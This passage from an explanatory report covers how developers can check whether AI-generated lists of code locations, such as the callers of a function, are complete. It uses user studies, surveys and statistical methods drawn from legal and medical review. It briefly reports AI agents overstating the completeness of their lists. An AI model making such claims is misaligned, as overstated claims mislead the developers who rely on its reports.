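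| Calls and class inheritance | 85.4% | 63.1% | 10% |
| Also data flow and configuration | 85.4% | 62.9% | 31% |

Basic information about calls and inheritance helped a little, but further detail added almost nothing on average. The clearer benefit was consistency, with the standard deviation of the success rate falling from 4.3 to 2.2 percentage points on 50 of the easier tasks, each run ten times.

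Most of these tasks required only one function, so the results provide little evidence about long lists. The comments also miss calls that static analysis usually misses, such as those made through `getattr`. But they show the agent the names of callers without requiring it to choose a special tool. In an earlier pilot with 20 tasks, Lin and colleagues gave agents a tool for looking up calls, but the agents mostly used text search. Xu's agents used the language server for about half of their searches when they had to list every call to a function. A developer who wants an agent to use "find references" should therefore ask for it explicitly.

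### A search that the developer can inspect and repeat

If a model lists 40 callers of `charge`, the list doesn't show whether the model searched the configuration files. A reader can tell that the command `git grep -n -w charge` includes them, because it has no restriction on file types. A developer who knows that the project also uses `take_payment` can see that the command doesn't search for that name and can add it.

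The developer can also save the search and run it again after other people change the code. Comparing the new output with the old shows which matches are new, so nobody has to review the whole list again. A query for a general rule, such as the one about arrays, also works on other codebases.

For the `charge` example, the safest approach is to use both the type checker, which finds `bill(order)`, and the text search, which finds the string and the configuration file.

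Reading a query is not enough to show that it is correct. Nazari and colleagues report that a cursory look at the query made the programmers who tried Merlin confident that the results were exhaustive, even though they had never used CodeQL. A condition such as `int[]` is easy to overlook in a quick read. Running the query on a few examples takes little longer and would expose the mistake if the examples include more than one type of array.

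## Surveys and user studies of how developers check AI answers

An experiment by Nazari and colleagues comes closest to studying how people answer questions that ask for every instance of something in code. They asked 18 programmers to find and fix every violation of three coding rules in a Java codebase. Each programmer had Merlin, the researchers' query-writing tool, for at least one rule and worked without it for at least one other. The programmers could use any other tools, including AI assistants, and had 40 minutes per rule.

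Two of the rules have come up before: constructors must not call overridable methods, and code must not compare arrays with `equals`. The third is that a class must not hand out its private data in a form that other code can change, as this one does:

```java
class Order {
    private Date placed = new Date();
    Date getPlaced() { return placed; }   // an instance
}
```

Code that calls `getPlaced` receives the order's own date object instead of a copy, so it can change the date without going through the class.

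Without Merlin, 15 of the 18 programmers (83 per cent) searched for literal text, such as keywords or patterns. This worked for most of them on the array rule, because the violations contain the text `.equals(`. It mostly failed on the constructor rule, where they could not come up with a suitable pattern. Some then read through the files by hand, also without success. With Merlin, nobody relied on literal text.

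The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the number of violations a participant found with the true number. The third column below is calculated from the second, assuming that accuracy with Merlin was at most 100 per cent.

| Rule | Accuracy with Merlin, as a multiple of accuracy without | Highest possible accuracy without Merlin | Time saved with Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructors and overridable methods | 5.6 | 18% | 35% |
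| Comparing arrays with `equals` | 1.6 | 63% | 18% |
| Handing out private data | 4.9 | 20% | 40% |

For the array rule, the differences in accuracy and time were too small to distinguish from chance, so a plain text search may have been nearly as good. For the constructor rule, participants without Merlin found fewer than one of the four violations on average, even on the most generous assumption.

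Some participants asked ChatGPT to write search patterns, while others handed the whole search to tools such as Gemini, Cursor or GitHub Copilot. Those who did so often waited a long time and got incomplete or inaccurate results. Nazari and colleagues do not report how many people this happened to.

Participants who worked without Merlin often worried that they had missed places in the code, and most of them had. With Merlin, they felt reassured after a quick look at its query. That confidence may have been justified for these three rules, but Merlin's average recall on the benchmark questions was only 0.62. Nazari and colleagues warn that users may trust its results too much.

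The study was small, and 13 of the participants were students while only three were professional developers. The researchers were testing their own tool, and they took the correct answers from a hand-written query in CodeQL, which Merlin also uses. They also chose rules with fewer than ten violations each, so the study can't show how people cope with a list of 40 or 400 violations.

### How scientists check generated code

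O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, studied a much larger group, but through what people wrote about their work. They collected 527 accounts from scientists who program, nearly all in the United States. Each respondent described one recent task, how they had used an AI tool for it and how they had decided that the output was acceptable. The researchers could classify 506 of the accounts. Many respondents mentioned more than one kind of check:

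| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output, other than plots | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot | 16.2% |
| Using their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Running a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asking the AI to explain its output | 2.8% |
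| Asking a colleague | 2.0% |

About half of the respondents described only one check. Developers can also become less careful about checking during a long session with an AI tool. One respondent wrote of their code that "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it".

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the output. Neither the kinds nor the number of checks they described reliably predicted this rating. Its correlation with the number of checks was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation was 0.33 with confidence in the AI tool and 0.30 with confidence in doing the task alone.

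O'Brien and colleagues give two possible explanations. Respondents may have made checks that they did not write down, in which case their accounts are not detailed enough to show a connection. Or trust in the tool may partly replace checking. The data are not sufficient to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a colleague's assurance that they have checked an AI answer is weak evidence of how thoroughly they checked it.

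More experienced programmers were more confident in their evaluations, but they did not describe more checks. They also tended to trust themselves more than the tool, while people with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the tool more.

These accounts date from July and August 2025, when 62 per cent of the respondents mainly used ChatGPT and only seven people named Claude Code. Agents, which can run and test code themselves, have since become much more common. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of respondents to its 2025 survey used agents at work every day, compared with 37 per cent in a smaller poll in April 2026. People who use agents may check differently, or leave more of the checking to the agent.

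### Why running the code does not reveal an omission

Most of the scientists had asked for code, and running it is a reasonable first check. Only 23 of the accounts were about understanding someone else's code, which is closer to asking for a list of callers. Running a program is a poor way to check such a list.

Suppose a developer asks a model for every place where a program writes a customer's email address to its log. The developer then hides the address in each place on the list:

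```python
log.info(mask(user.email))    # on the list, now fixed
log.info(user.email)          # missing from the list
```

Both lines run without an error. The omission is in the second line, which nobody has edited, so it behaves as it did before. Reading the changed code doesn't reveal the omission either, because that line is not part of the change. A developer inspecting the log would see the problem only if the program happened to reach that line while they were watching.

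O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that stay within the exchange between the person and the tool from checks that bring in outside evidence. Running generated code, looking at its output and asking the same AI for an explanation are of the first kind. Outside evidence can come from a hand calculation, an existing program that does the same job or a colleague's review. One respondent, for instance, made two small data files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the code on them. For the logging question, a separate text search for `email` would be outside evidence, because its results don't depend on the model's list.

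### Surveys of professional developers

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses over seven weeks. One question was how much people trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work. These are the answers of the 14,304 people who responded to it:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
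| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow says that 87 per cent of respondents have some trust in AI output, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, but the two figures are not comparable. The 87 per cent includes respondents who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, and the 2025 survey offered different answer choices. The real increase could be much smaller.

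The most common answer, trusting output that is easy to verify, can mislead people when the output is a list. Someone who opens the files and confirms 36 entries may well feel they have verified the list, even if four callers are missing.

In the survey, 93 per cent of respondents to another question said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to name their sources. For a list of callers, the sources are file names and line numbers, which a developer can use to check the listed callers but not to find missing ones.

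The trust question covers all AI output, so it can't show whether developers treat answers about a codebase differently from generated code. About half of respondents to the same survey use AI to understand a codebase that is new to them, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

Developers also seem to consult other sources. *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller Stack Overflow poll about learning, in which only 1 per cent of respondents used AI alone and 58 per cent used both AI and technical documentation. Documentation can help developers check how a function works, but it rarely lists every place that calls it.

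The respondents are not a random sample of developers. As Our World in Data points out, people who often use Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells verified technical knowledge to businesses that build or use AI.

Sonar, which makes a code-checking program called SonarQube, asked more directly about verification, but its survey covered code written by AI rather than AI answers to questions about code. It surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers in October 2025, recruited from its own user community and more widely, according to *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

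Sonar found that 96 per cent of the developers it surveyed did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48 per cent always verified it before committing it. One reason may be the effort, since 38 per cent said that AI-generated code takes more work to review than code written by colleagues.

Sonar's 48 per cent is the share of people who say they always verify AI output, whereas Stack Overflow's 48 per cent is the share who trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Readers can infer little from Sonar's figure about how thorough the checks are, because a developer who runs the code once and one who reads every line could both say they always verify it.

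Sonar sells SonarQube, so it benefits if companies believe they verify too little. In its full report, Sonar calls SonarQube "the essential verification layer for AI code". It also reports that SonarQube users are 44 per cent less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. But companies that buy SonarQube may be more careful in other ways, so this doesn't show that it prevents outages. The answers about trust and verification are more useful, though respondents were describing their own diligence and may have overstated it.

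### Over-reliance on AI output

Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept a system's output more readily than its accuracy justifies. It can affect how programmers judge their own work. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

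O'Brien and colleagues review other research on the causes, including a finding that people rely more on an AI when checking its output takes a lot of effort. This is a problem for questions that ask for every instance, because looking for missing instances is laborious.

Gu and colleagues watched 22 data analysts verify AI-generated analyses. The analysts began by trying to understand what the AI had done, and turned to the data once something looked wrong. An analyst who works this way will catch an implausible total. But a list of 36 correct callers that omits others contains nothing that looks wrong, so it may never prompt the more thorough check.

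Explanations don't reliably prevent over-reliance on AI answers. Bansal and colleagues found that an explanation can make people rely more on an AI's answer, whether or not the answer is right. Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance by making people engage with a problem before they saw the AI's answer, although this took more effort.

Before reading the model's list, a developer could adapt this by running a rough text search or writing down the folders where they expect instances. If the search found matches in 30 files, a list of 7 looks suspicious. None of these experiments tested lists of code locations, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

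### Whether people notice what is missing

Some of the best evidence on how well people notice omissions comes from medicine, where doctors now review notes and messages drafted by AI. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, Biro and colleagues planted errors in such drafts. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only about a quarter to a third of each.

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* appears to describe the same experiment. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed these errors before the replies went out.

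By contrast, the model judges in the clinical-note experiments were much worse at recognising omissions than at recognising added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues conclude that this difference seems to be characteristic of models and not of reviewing in general.

That conclusion needs more evidence. Twenty physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts, so there were only 80 chances to correct one. If half of the errors were omissions, the margin of error on the difference between the two detection rates would be about 20 percentage points. People could therefore be noticeably worse at spotting omissions without this experiment showing it.

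The physicians were editing replies as part of a simulated working day, while the model judges only had to evaluate a note, so the comparison also does not show that people are better than models at finding omissions. The physicians' similar rates for the two kinds of error may only mean that they were not looking closely enough to catch either.

In Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine (14 of the 18 contained no planted error). This is a hypothesis, since they did not vary the number of faulty drafts. If they are right, a coding agent that usually gives complete lists could make developers less likely to notice the occasional incomplete one.

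People can find omissions when they know the material or compare it systematically. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. Fox and colleagues also cite three audits of AI-drafted notes in which omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of the errors people found. In both cases, we don't know how many omissions the reviewers overlooked, because nobody had planted a known number.

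Developers may find it harder than these physicians did. A physician checking a reply can see the patient's message and knows roughly what a good reply should contain. A developer reading a list of callers often doesn't know what the list should contain, especially in an unfamiliar codebase, and the missing callers may be in files they have never opened.

### How often developers check that a list is complete

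None of these studies or surveys measured how often developers check whether an AI-generated list is complete. Nazari and colleagues report that participants worried about missed places, but not how many searched again as a result. Sonar asked whether developers verify code, not whether they check lists for missing items.

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the scientists' checks into twelve categories, none specifically for missing items. Some respondents did check for missing items, including one who looked at whether the program had "fully loaded the date ranges I was looking for", but readers can't distinguish this from a quick glance at the output in the table's categories.

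Yang and colleagues collected 110 overstated claims of completeness, which show that some users notice such claims. The collection leaves out the claims that users accepted, so it can't show how often users notice.

An experiment could directly measure how developers check AI-generated lists for missing items. Researchers could give developers a function to change and an AI-generated list of its callers. Some lists would be complete, while others would lack, say, 4 of 40 callers. The researchers could then record how many developers searched for more callers before making the change, how many of the missing callers they found, and how much time developers given complete lists spent checking them.

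## How much checking an answer is worth

A developer who receives a list of 40 callers of a function has to decide whether to act on it or keep looking. The decision depends on how many callers are probably missing, how much harm a missing one would do and how long it would take to find. An agent's statement that its list is complete is weak evidence, so the developer needs another way to estimate how many callers are missing.

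Other professions have worked on this problem for decades. Systematic reviewers try to find every study on a question, lawyers have to hand over the relevant documents from collections of millions, and software inspectors want to know how many defects they have missed. Their methods also suit lists of code locations, although the studies described here tested them on medical papers, legal files and inspection data.

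These fields rely on estimates because people judge their own thoroughness badly. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident. They kept searching until they believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20 per cent. Of the documents they retrieved, 79 per cent were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack warn that people often mistake such high precision for high recall.

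### Testing a list with instances the developer already knows

The Cursor user who was looking for 26 files knew the right total. Most developers know only a few of the instances, but those are enough for a known-item test. The developer writes them down before asking, does not mention them to the model, and then counts how many appear in the model's answer.

Systematic reviewers use the same test on their database searches and call the result relative recall. *Validation of an interprofessional education search strategy in PubMed* explains that researchers cannot know how many relevant records a database holds without screening all of them, so they measure how much of a known set of relevant records the search retrieves. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* supports the method for researchers who lack the resources to search extensively by hand.

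Suppose the developer knew ten instances and all ten are on the list. If the list's recall is *r* and the known instances are typical, the chance of this result is *r* multiplied by itself ten times:

```
P(all 10 known instances are on the list) = r^10
0.74^10 ≈ 0.05
```

A list with a recall of 74 per cent would pass the test only one time in twenty, and a worse list would pass even less often. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that recall is at least 74 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of known instances. Its last column assumes a list with 100 correct entries.

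| Known instances, all on the list | Recall is at least | Omissions this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 171 |
| 5 | 55% | 82 |
| 10 | 74% | 35 |
| 20 | 86% | 16 |
| 59 | 95% | 5 |

So passing the test is only modest evidence that the list is complete. Failing it is more informative, because a single missing instance proves that the list is incomplete and may show why.

Kadam (2026), for example, tested the literature search for *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of techniques for improving AI-generated code. Before looking at any results, Kadam chose 32 papers that the search ought to find and set a target of finding 85 per cent of them. The first search found 22, or 69 per cent. Some of the missing papers used "code LM" instead of "LLM", and others described repairing or optimising code without using the phrase "code generation". After Kadam broadened the terms, the search found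 30 of the 32, or 94 per cent.

Kadam calls the second figure optimistic, because some of the new terms came from the papers that the first search had missed. A separate check of 21 journals and conferences for papers with matching titles found 71 that seemed relevant. The revised search had found 55 of them, or 77.5 per cent. A developer who improves a search after a failed test faces the same problem. If `bill(order)` was missing and the developer then tells the agent about aliases, the call's appearance on the next list proves little. The developer would do better to keep half of the known instances back for the second test.

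The known instances also have to be typical of the rest. *Electronic search strategies to identify reports of cluster randomized trials in MEDLINE* tested one simple search on sets of trials from several published reviews. The search found 140 of 145 trials from one review but only 15 of 21 from another, although both reviews covered primary care. A developer usually remembers calls in the files they work on, and those are often direct calls that an agent also finds easily. A list can contain all ten calls the developer remembers and still lack most of the calls made under an alias.

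The developer can deliberately include unusual instances, such as a call in generated code or a name in a configuration file. The test is then more likely to expose gaps, but the 74 per cent figure no longer applies because the known instances are harder to find than average.

### Sampling what the list leaves out

A developer who knows no instances can look at a random sample of what the list leaves out. Suppose 2,000 files are not on the list, and the developer reads 150 of them, chosen at random, without finding an instance. If a share *m* of the 2,000 files contained one, the chance of this result would be:

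```
P(no instance in 150 files) = (1 − m)^150
(1 − 0.02)^150 ≈ 0.05
```

So at most about 2 per cent of the unlisted files contain an instance, again with 95 per cent confidence. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of *n* cases shows an event, the upper limit for its rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule to side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

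Two per cent of 2,000 files is 40 files. If the agent's list also has 40 files, its recall could be as low as 50 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99 per cent confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, and the same sample is consistent with up to about 60 missed files.

The calculation also assumes that the developer recognises every instance in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises authors who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the developer skims and would notice only half the instances, the upper limit doubles to about 80 files.

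Lawyers have long used such samples. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) uses the term elusion for what they measure, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Grossman and Cormack show why elusion means little on its own. If 1 per cent of a collection is relevant, a review that finds nothing has an elusion of only 1 per cent. The developer has to convert the percentage into a number of missed instances and compare it with the number on the list.

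A sample of 2,399 documents can estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points, which led to an "odd fixation" on that number among legal reviewers, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). But that margin is useless when only 1 or 2 per cent of the collection is relevant.

### Sampling text matches instead of files

A developer can get much more out of the same effort by sampling only the places where an instance is likely. Suppose a text search for `charge` returns 300 lines and the agent's list contains 40 of them, which leaves 260. The table compares two samples of 150, neither of which contains an instance:

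| What the developer samples | Number not on the list | Upper limit | Instances that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2,000 | 2% | in 40 files |
| Lines that contain `charge` | 260 | 2% | 5 |

The rule of three slightly overstates the limit for the lines, which is exactly 3, because the sample covers more than half of them. Judging 150 lines also takes much less time than reading 150 files. With only 260 lines, the developer might as well have a model label every one, but sampling saves work when a search returns thousands.

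The smaller limit applies only to the 260 lines that contain the word. Those lines don't include the call `bill(order)` or any call whose name the program assembles from parts, so there could be any number of such calls even if the result for the lines is perfect. A random sample of the remaining files can reveal them if they are common, but will probably miss them if there are only one or two.

For rare cases, Grossman and Cormack recommend targeted searches for the kinds of items a reviewer might have overlooked, which they compare to how auditors choose accounts to examine. In the `charge` example, the developer could search for import lines that rename the function, for `getattr`, and for the word "billing" in configuration files. These searches don't produce a percentage, but they are far more likely than a random sample to find the one unusual call.

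### Sampling every group the agent rejected

An agent can miss an instance because its search never returned the line, or because the model read the line and rejected it. Checking a sample of only the unreturned lines or only the rejected lines doesn't show how many instances are in the other group.

This mistake inflated the measured recall of a legal review. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which a team of 24 people and a ranking program reviewed 45,004 documents. The program chose which documents to show the reviewers. A sample of the documents it had set aside contained nothing relevant, which suggested a recall of 100 per cent. When an expert judged a random sample of the entire collection, recall was 64 per cent. That sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the true figure could be about 11 points higher or lower.

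ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* quotes the study's explanation that the reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents, which a sample of what the program set aside could not include. The article's author works for an e-discovery company, but the arithmetic in its invented example is easy to check. Reviewers accept 250,000 documents and reject 750,000, while 4 million remain unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, so recall appears to be 76 per cent (250,000 out of 330,000). Samples of the other two groups then show that only 225,000 of the accepted documents are relevant and that the reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000, so recall is actually 37 per cent (225,000 out of 605,000).

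For code, the developer should therefore ask the agent to save the candidates it rejected. If the developer checks a random sample of 65 of the 260 rejected lines and finds two real calls, the agent probably rejected about eight in total, since the sample is a quarter of the lines. The developer should also look at why the agent rejected those two, since the same misunderstanding may explain the rest.

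People may judge a sample more strictly when they hope to find nothing in it. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe a lawsuit in Ireland involving more than 300 million documents. They found recall estimates based on elusion samples, which are drawn from the rejected documents, "highly unreliable". They argue that reviewers have an incentive to mark few of these documents as relevant, because each one lowers the recall of their own work. Grossman and Cormack's remedy is to shuffle accepted and rejected documents together and have someone judge them without knowing which is which. This is worth doing for a vague criterion such as "trusts user input", but it matters less for calls to a named function, which leave little room for interpretation.

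The developer should also choose the sample size in advance. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* describes a dilemma for reviewers, who "must stop to have an estimate, but must have an estimate to stop". Many of them estimate repeatedly and stop as soon as one estimate exceeds their target, which makes them more likely to stop because of a lucky sample. If 2 per cent of the files contain an instance, a sample of 50 files has a 36 per cent chance of containing none, and there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one of three such samples will contain none. A developer who has drawn three samples should pool them and count every instance found.

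### Comparing two independent lists

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then checking how many in the next catch carry a mark. If many do, the population is small. Software researchers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of defects, with two inspectors' findings in place of the two catches. It also works with two lists of instances.

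Suppose one agent starts from a text search and finds 20 callers. Another goes through the project folder by folder and finds 18, and 15 callers are on both lists. The second list contains 15 of the 20 callers on the first, or 75 per cent. If the second agent was equally good at finding all the other callers, its 18 callers are 75 per cent of the total:

```
total = 18 / (15 / 20) = 20 × 18 / 15 = 24
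found = 20 + 18 − 15 = 23
```

About one caller is missing. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, reach the same formula through a table with one unknown cell:

| | On the second list | Not on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 15 | 5 |
| Not on the first list | 3 | ? |

If being on the first list doesn't change a caller's chance of being on the second, the two rows must have the same proportions. The first row has three callers on the second list for every one that is not, so the unknown cell is 3 / 3 = 1.

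El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a version by the statistician Chapman, which corrects for bias in small samples:

```
total = (20 + 1) × (18 + 1) / (15 + 1) − 1 = 23.9
```

Chapman's version also gives an answer when the lists have nothing in common, whereas the simple formula would divide by zero. With either version, the developer first has to remove wrong entries, because a wrong entry on only one list makes the overlap look smaller and the estimated total too high.

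### Why two runs of one model give too low an estimate

The formula treats every instance as equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the project really has 40 callers, and 24 call `charge` by name while 16 use an alias. If both agents search only for the name, they can still produce lists of 20 and 18 with 15 in common. The estimate is again 24, so the developer concludes that the agents have found 96 per cent of the callers, when they have found only 58 per cent. The 16 aliased calls don't affect the estimate because neither agent could find them.

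El-Emam and Laitenberger measured this kind of error by simulating thousands of inspections of a document with 30 defects. In the part shown here, each of two capable inspectors had a 72 per cent chance of finding an easy defect and an 8 per cent chance of finding a hard one. The estimates are medians for Chapman's version.

| Hard defects among the 30 | Defects found by the two inspectors, on average | Estimated total |
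|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 22 |
| 20 | 12 | 14 |

In all three cases, the estimate suggests that the inspectors have found about 90 per cent of the defects, but in the last case they have actually found only 41 per cent.

Real inspections gave similar results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared estimates with the known number of defects in requirements documents. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were usually too low. With four or more, the versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others worked best. Briand and colleagues also point out that underestimating can do much more harm than overestimating, because it leads people to stop inspecting too soon.

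Two runs of the same model are a particularly bad choice for this method. They tend to use the same search words and make the same misjudgements, as the repeated runs in the bug-finding benchmark showed. In the extreme case, both runs use the same search command and return the same 20 callers, and the formula gives a total of 20 even if both missed others. Lists from different methods, such as a text search and a type checker, are more likely to miss different items.

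The estimate will be too high if the two search methods differ too much. For example, if one covers only Python files and the other mostly configuration files, they will find few of the same instances. But estimates are more often too low, so a high estimate is a better reason to keep searching than a low one is to stop.

An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger assume that a team inspects a document again if it has found less than a set share of the estimated total, such as 57 per cent. Suppose the team has found 20 of 30 defects but estimates the total at 24. It believes it has found 83 per cent when the true figure is 67 per cent, but both are above the threshold, so the decision is the same. In the simulations, Chapman's version led to better decisions than never inspecting again. A developer who needs all 40 callers has far less room for error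 than a team that is content with 57 per cent.

### Comparing the next check with its cost

Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, define the objective of document review as finding as much relevant information as possible "with reasonable effort". For a developer, how much effort is reasonable depends on what an omission would cost. Another check is worth making as long as the expected cost of the omissions it would find is higher than the cost of the check:

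```
M × d × L > C

M = expected number of missing instances
d = share of them that the check would find
L = cost of an omission that nobody finds in time
C = cost of the check
```

After each check, the expected number of missing instances falls to M × (1 − d), so each further check is worth less. It makes sense to start with the check that finds the most missing instances for the effort it takes.

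The tests above give rough values for M. If a list of 36 correct entries contains nine of ten known instances, its recall is probably about 90 per cent, so about four instances are missing. A sample with no instances gives an upper limit, such as 40 files, and the expected number is lower. The developer can use the upper limit when missing an instance would be very harmful, and a lower guess otherwise.

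The table below applies the rule to three cases. All the numbers are invented, so a developer would have to replace them with their own estimates.

| Case | Next check | M | d | L | Expected saving | C | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar code | One text search | 4 | 50% | 2 min | 4 min | 1 min | Yes |
| Unfamiliar code | Labelling every match | 2 | 75% | 2 min | 3 min | 20 min | No |
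| Rename, after compiling | Text search for the old name | 0.2 | 90% | 4 hours | 43 min | 5 min | Yes |
| Rename, after compiling | Reading all configuration files | 0.02 | 50% | 4 hours | 2 min | 60 min | No |
| Security fix | Labelling every match | 2 | 70% | 100 hours | 140 hours | 2 hours | Yes |
| Security fix | Static-analysis query | 0.6 | 50% | 100 hours | 30 hours | 8 hours | Yes |
| Security fix | Reading every log statement | 0.3 | 67% | 100 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours | No |

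A new team member who is learning the codebase asks which modules use the billing code and gets a list that is missing four of them. They will probably come across the missing modules later and lose a couple of minutes each time. A quick text search is worth doing, but a more thorough check is not, unless they go on to use the list for something else, such as deciding which modules to update.

Suppose an agent renames a function and misses 8 of 40 calls. The compiler reports all eight within minutes, and the developer has to make those edits anyway, so checking the agent's list by hand first would save almost no time. Suppose there is also a one in five chance that the old name remains in a string or a configuration file, where it would cause a failure that takes four hours to trace. A five-minute text search for the old name is well worth doing, but spending another hour reading configuration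 files is not.

**A security fix.** In the earlier example of hiding customers' email addresses in a program's log, the program gives no error if the developer misses a place. Suppose a leak would create an estimated 100 hours of work for the company. Two thorough checks are clearly worthwhile, but reading every log statement is not, because it takes 40 hours and saves an expected 20. If a leak would create 1,000 hours of work, the expected saving rises to 200 hours, and reading every statement is worthwhile.

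The rule adds up the harm from separate omissions, which is wrong if a single omission is enough to cause all the harm. Suppose four places in a program let an attacker in, and a check has a 50 per cent chance of finding each. The check will find two on average, but it has only a 6 per cent chance of finding all four, and the attacker needs only one. In such cases, the developer should replace M × d with the amount by which the check lowers the chance that any omission remains. Partial checks are then worth much less. It may be better to change the program so that it no longer depends on a complete list, for example by having the logging function itself hide anything that looks like an email address.

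Similarly, if a developer deletes a database column that seems unused but one program still needs it, the data may be gone for good. Reducing L often takes less work here than searching again. The developer can make a backup and block access to the column for a few weeks before deleting it. A program that still needs the column then produces an error message instead of losing data. The waiting period will not reveal a program that runs only once a year, so the developer has to keep the backup for more than a year.

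### Arguments for light checking

Checking always takes time, whereas many omissions never do any harm. In the comparison of search tools on *CodeScaleBench*, agents that retrieved many more of the relevant files did hardly any better at their tasks. Software teams have long accepted incomplete inspections, though that doesn't mean they are wise to. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which inspections found 57 per cent of defects on average, and a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of the respondents had never inspected anything a second time.

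Legal practice also tolerates omissions. Grossman and Cormack consider an estimated recall of 70 per cent consistent with an adequate review, provided precision is similar and the review hasn't missed an important new kind of document. Their main reason is that two qualified reviewers disagree about relevance roughly 30 per cent of the time, so even someone who carefully read every document would find it hard to score higher. In the Redgrave study, the expert whose judgements served as the reference answer changed ten of them after reading an AI system's reasoning.

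The same argument applies to code when the criterion is vague, but it does not excuse a missing call to a named function.

### Arguments for exhaustive checking

Developers are likely to underestimate M because the instances they already know are often the easy ones, and repeated runs miss some of the same instances. Experience doesn't correct the error, because many omissions go unnoticed.

The missing instances may also matter more than those on the list. Grossman and Cormack say that most relevant documents in a typical case resemble one another and may be only marginally important, while a few unusual ones can be very important. They consider a review deficient if it systematically leaves out the unusual documents, whatever its recall. In code, an agent might find 39 ordinary calls to `charge` and miss the one in an old script that issues refunds without the usual safeguards.

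Checking a sample of realistic size cannot establish that nothing is missing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that recall is at least 99 per cent, a developer would need 299 typical known instances and would have to find every one of them on the AI's list. For most functions, it would be quicker to check every candidate.

Checking every candidate also takes much less time than it used to. In the Redgrave study, a generative AI tool found 88 per cent of the relevant documents and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, according to Cameron. The team of 24 people found 64 per cent in 1,123 hours. The tool flagged more irrelevant documents, so some of the time saved would go into removing those. Still, a much lower C makes many more checks worthwhile under the cost rule. If a model can label 260 matching lines in a few minutes, a developer fixing a security flaw has little reason to sample 150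 of them. The time saved is better spent on aliases, generated code and file types that the search did not cover.
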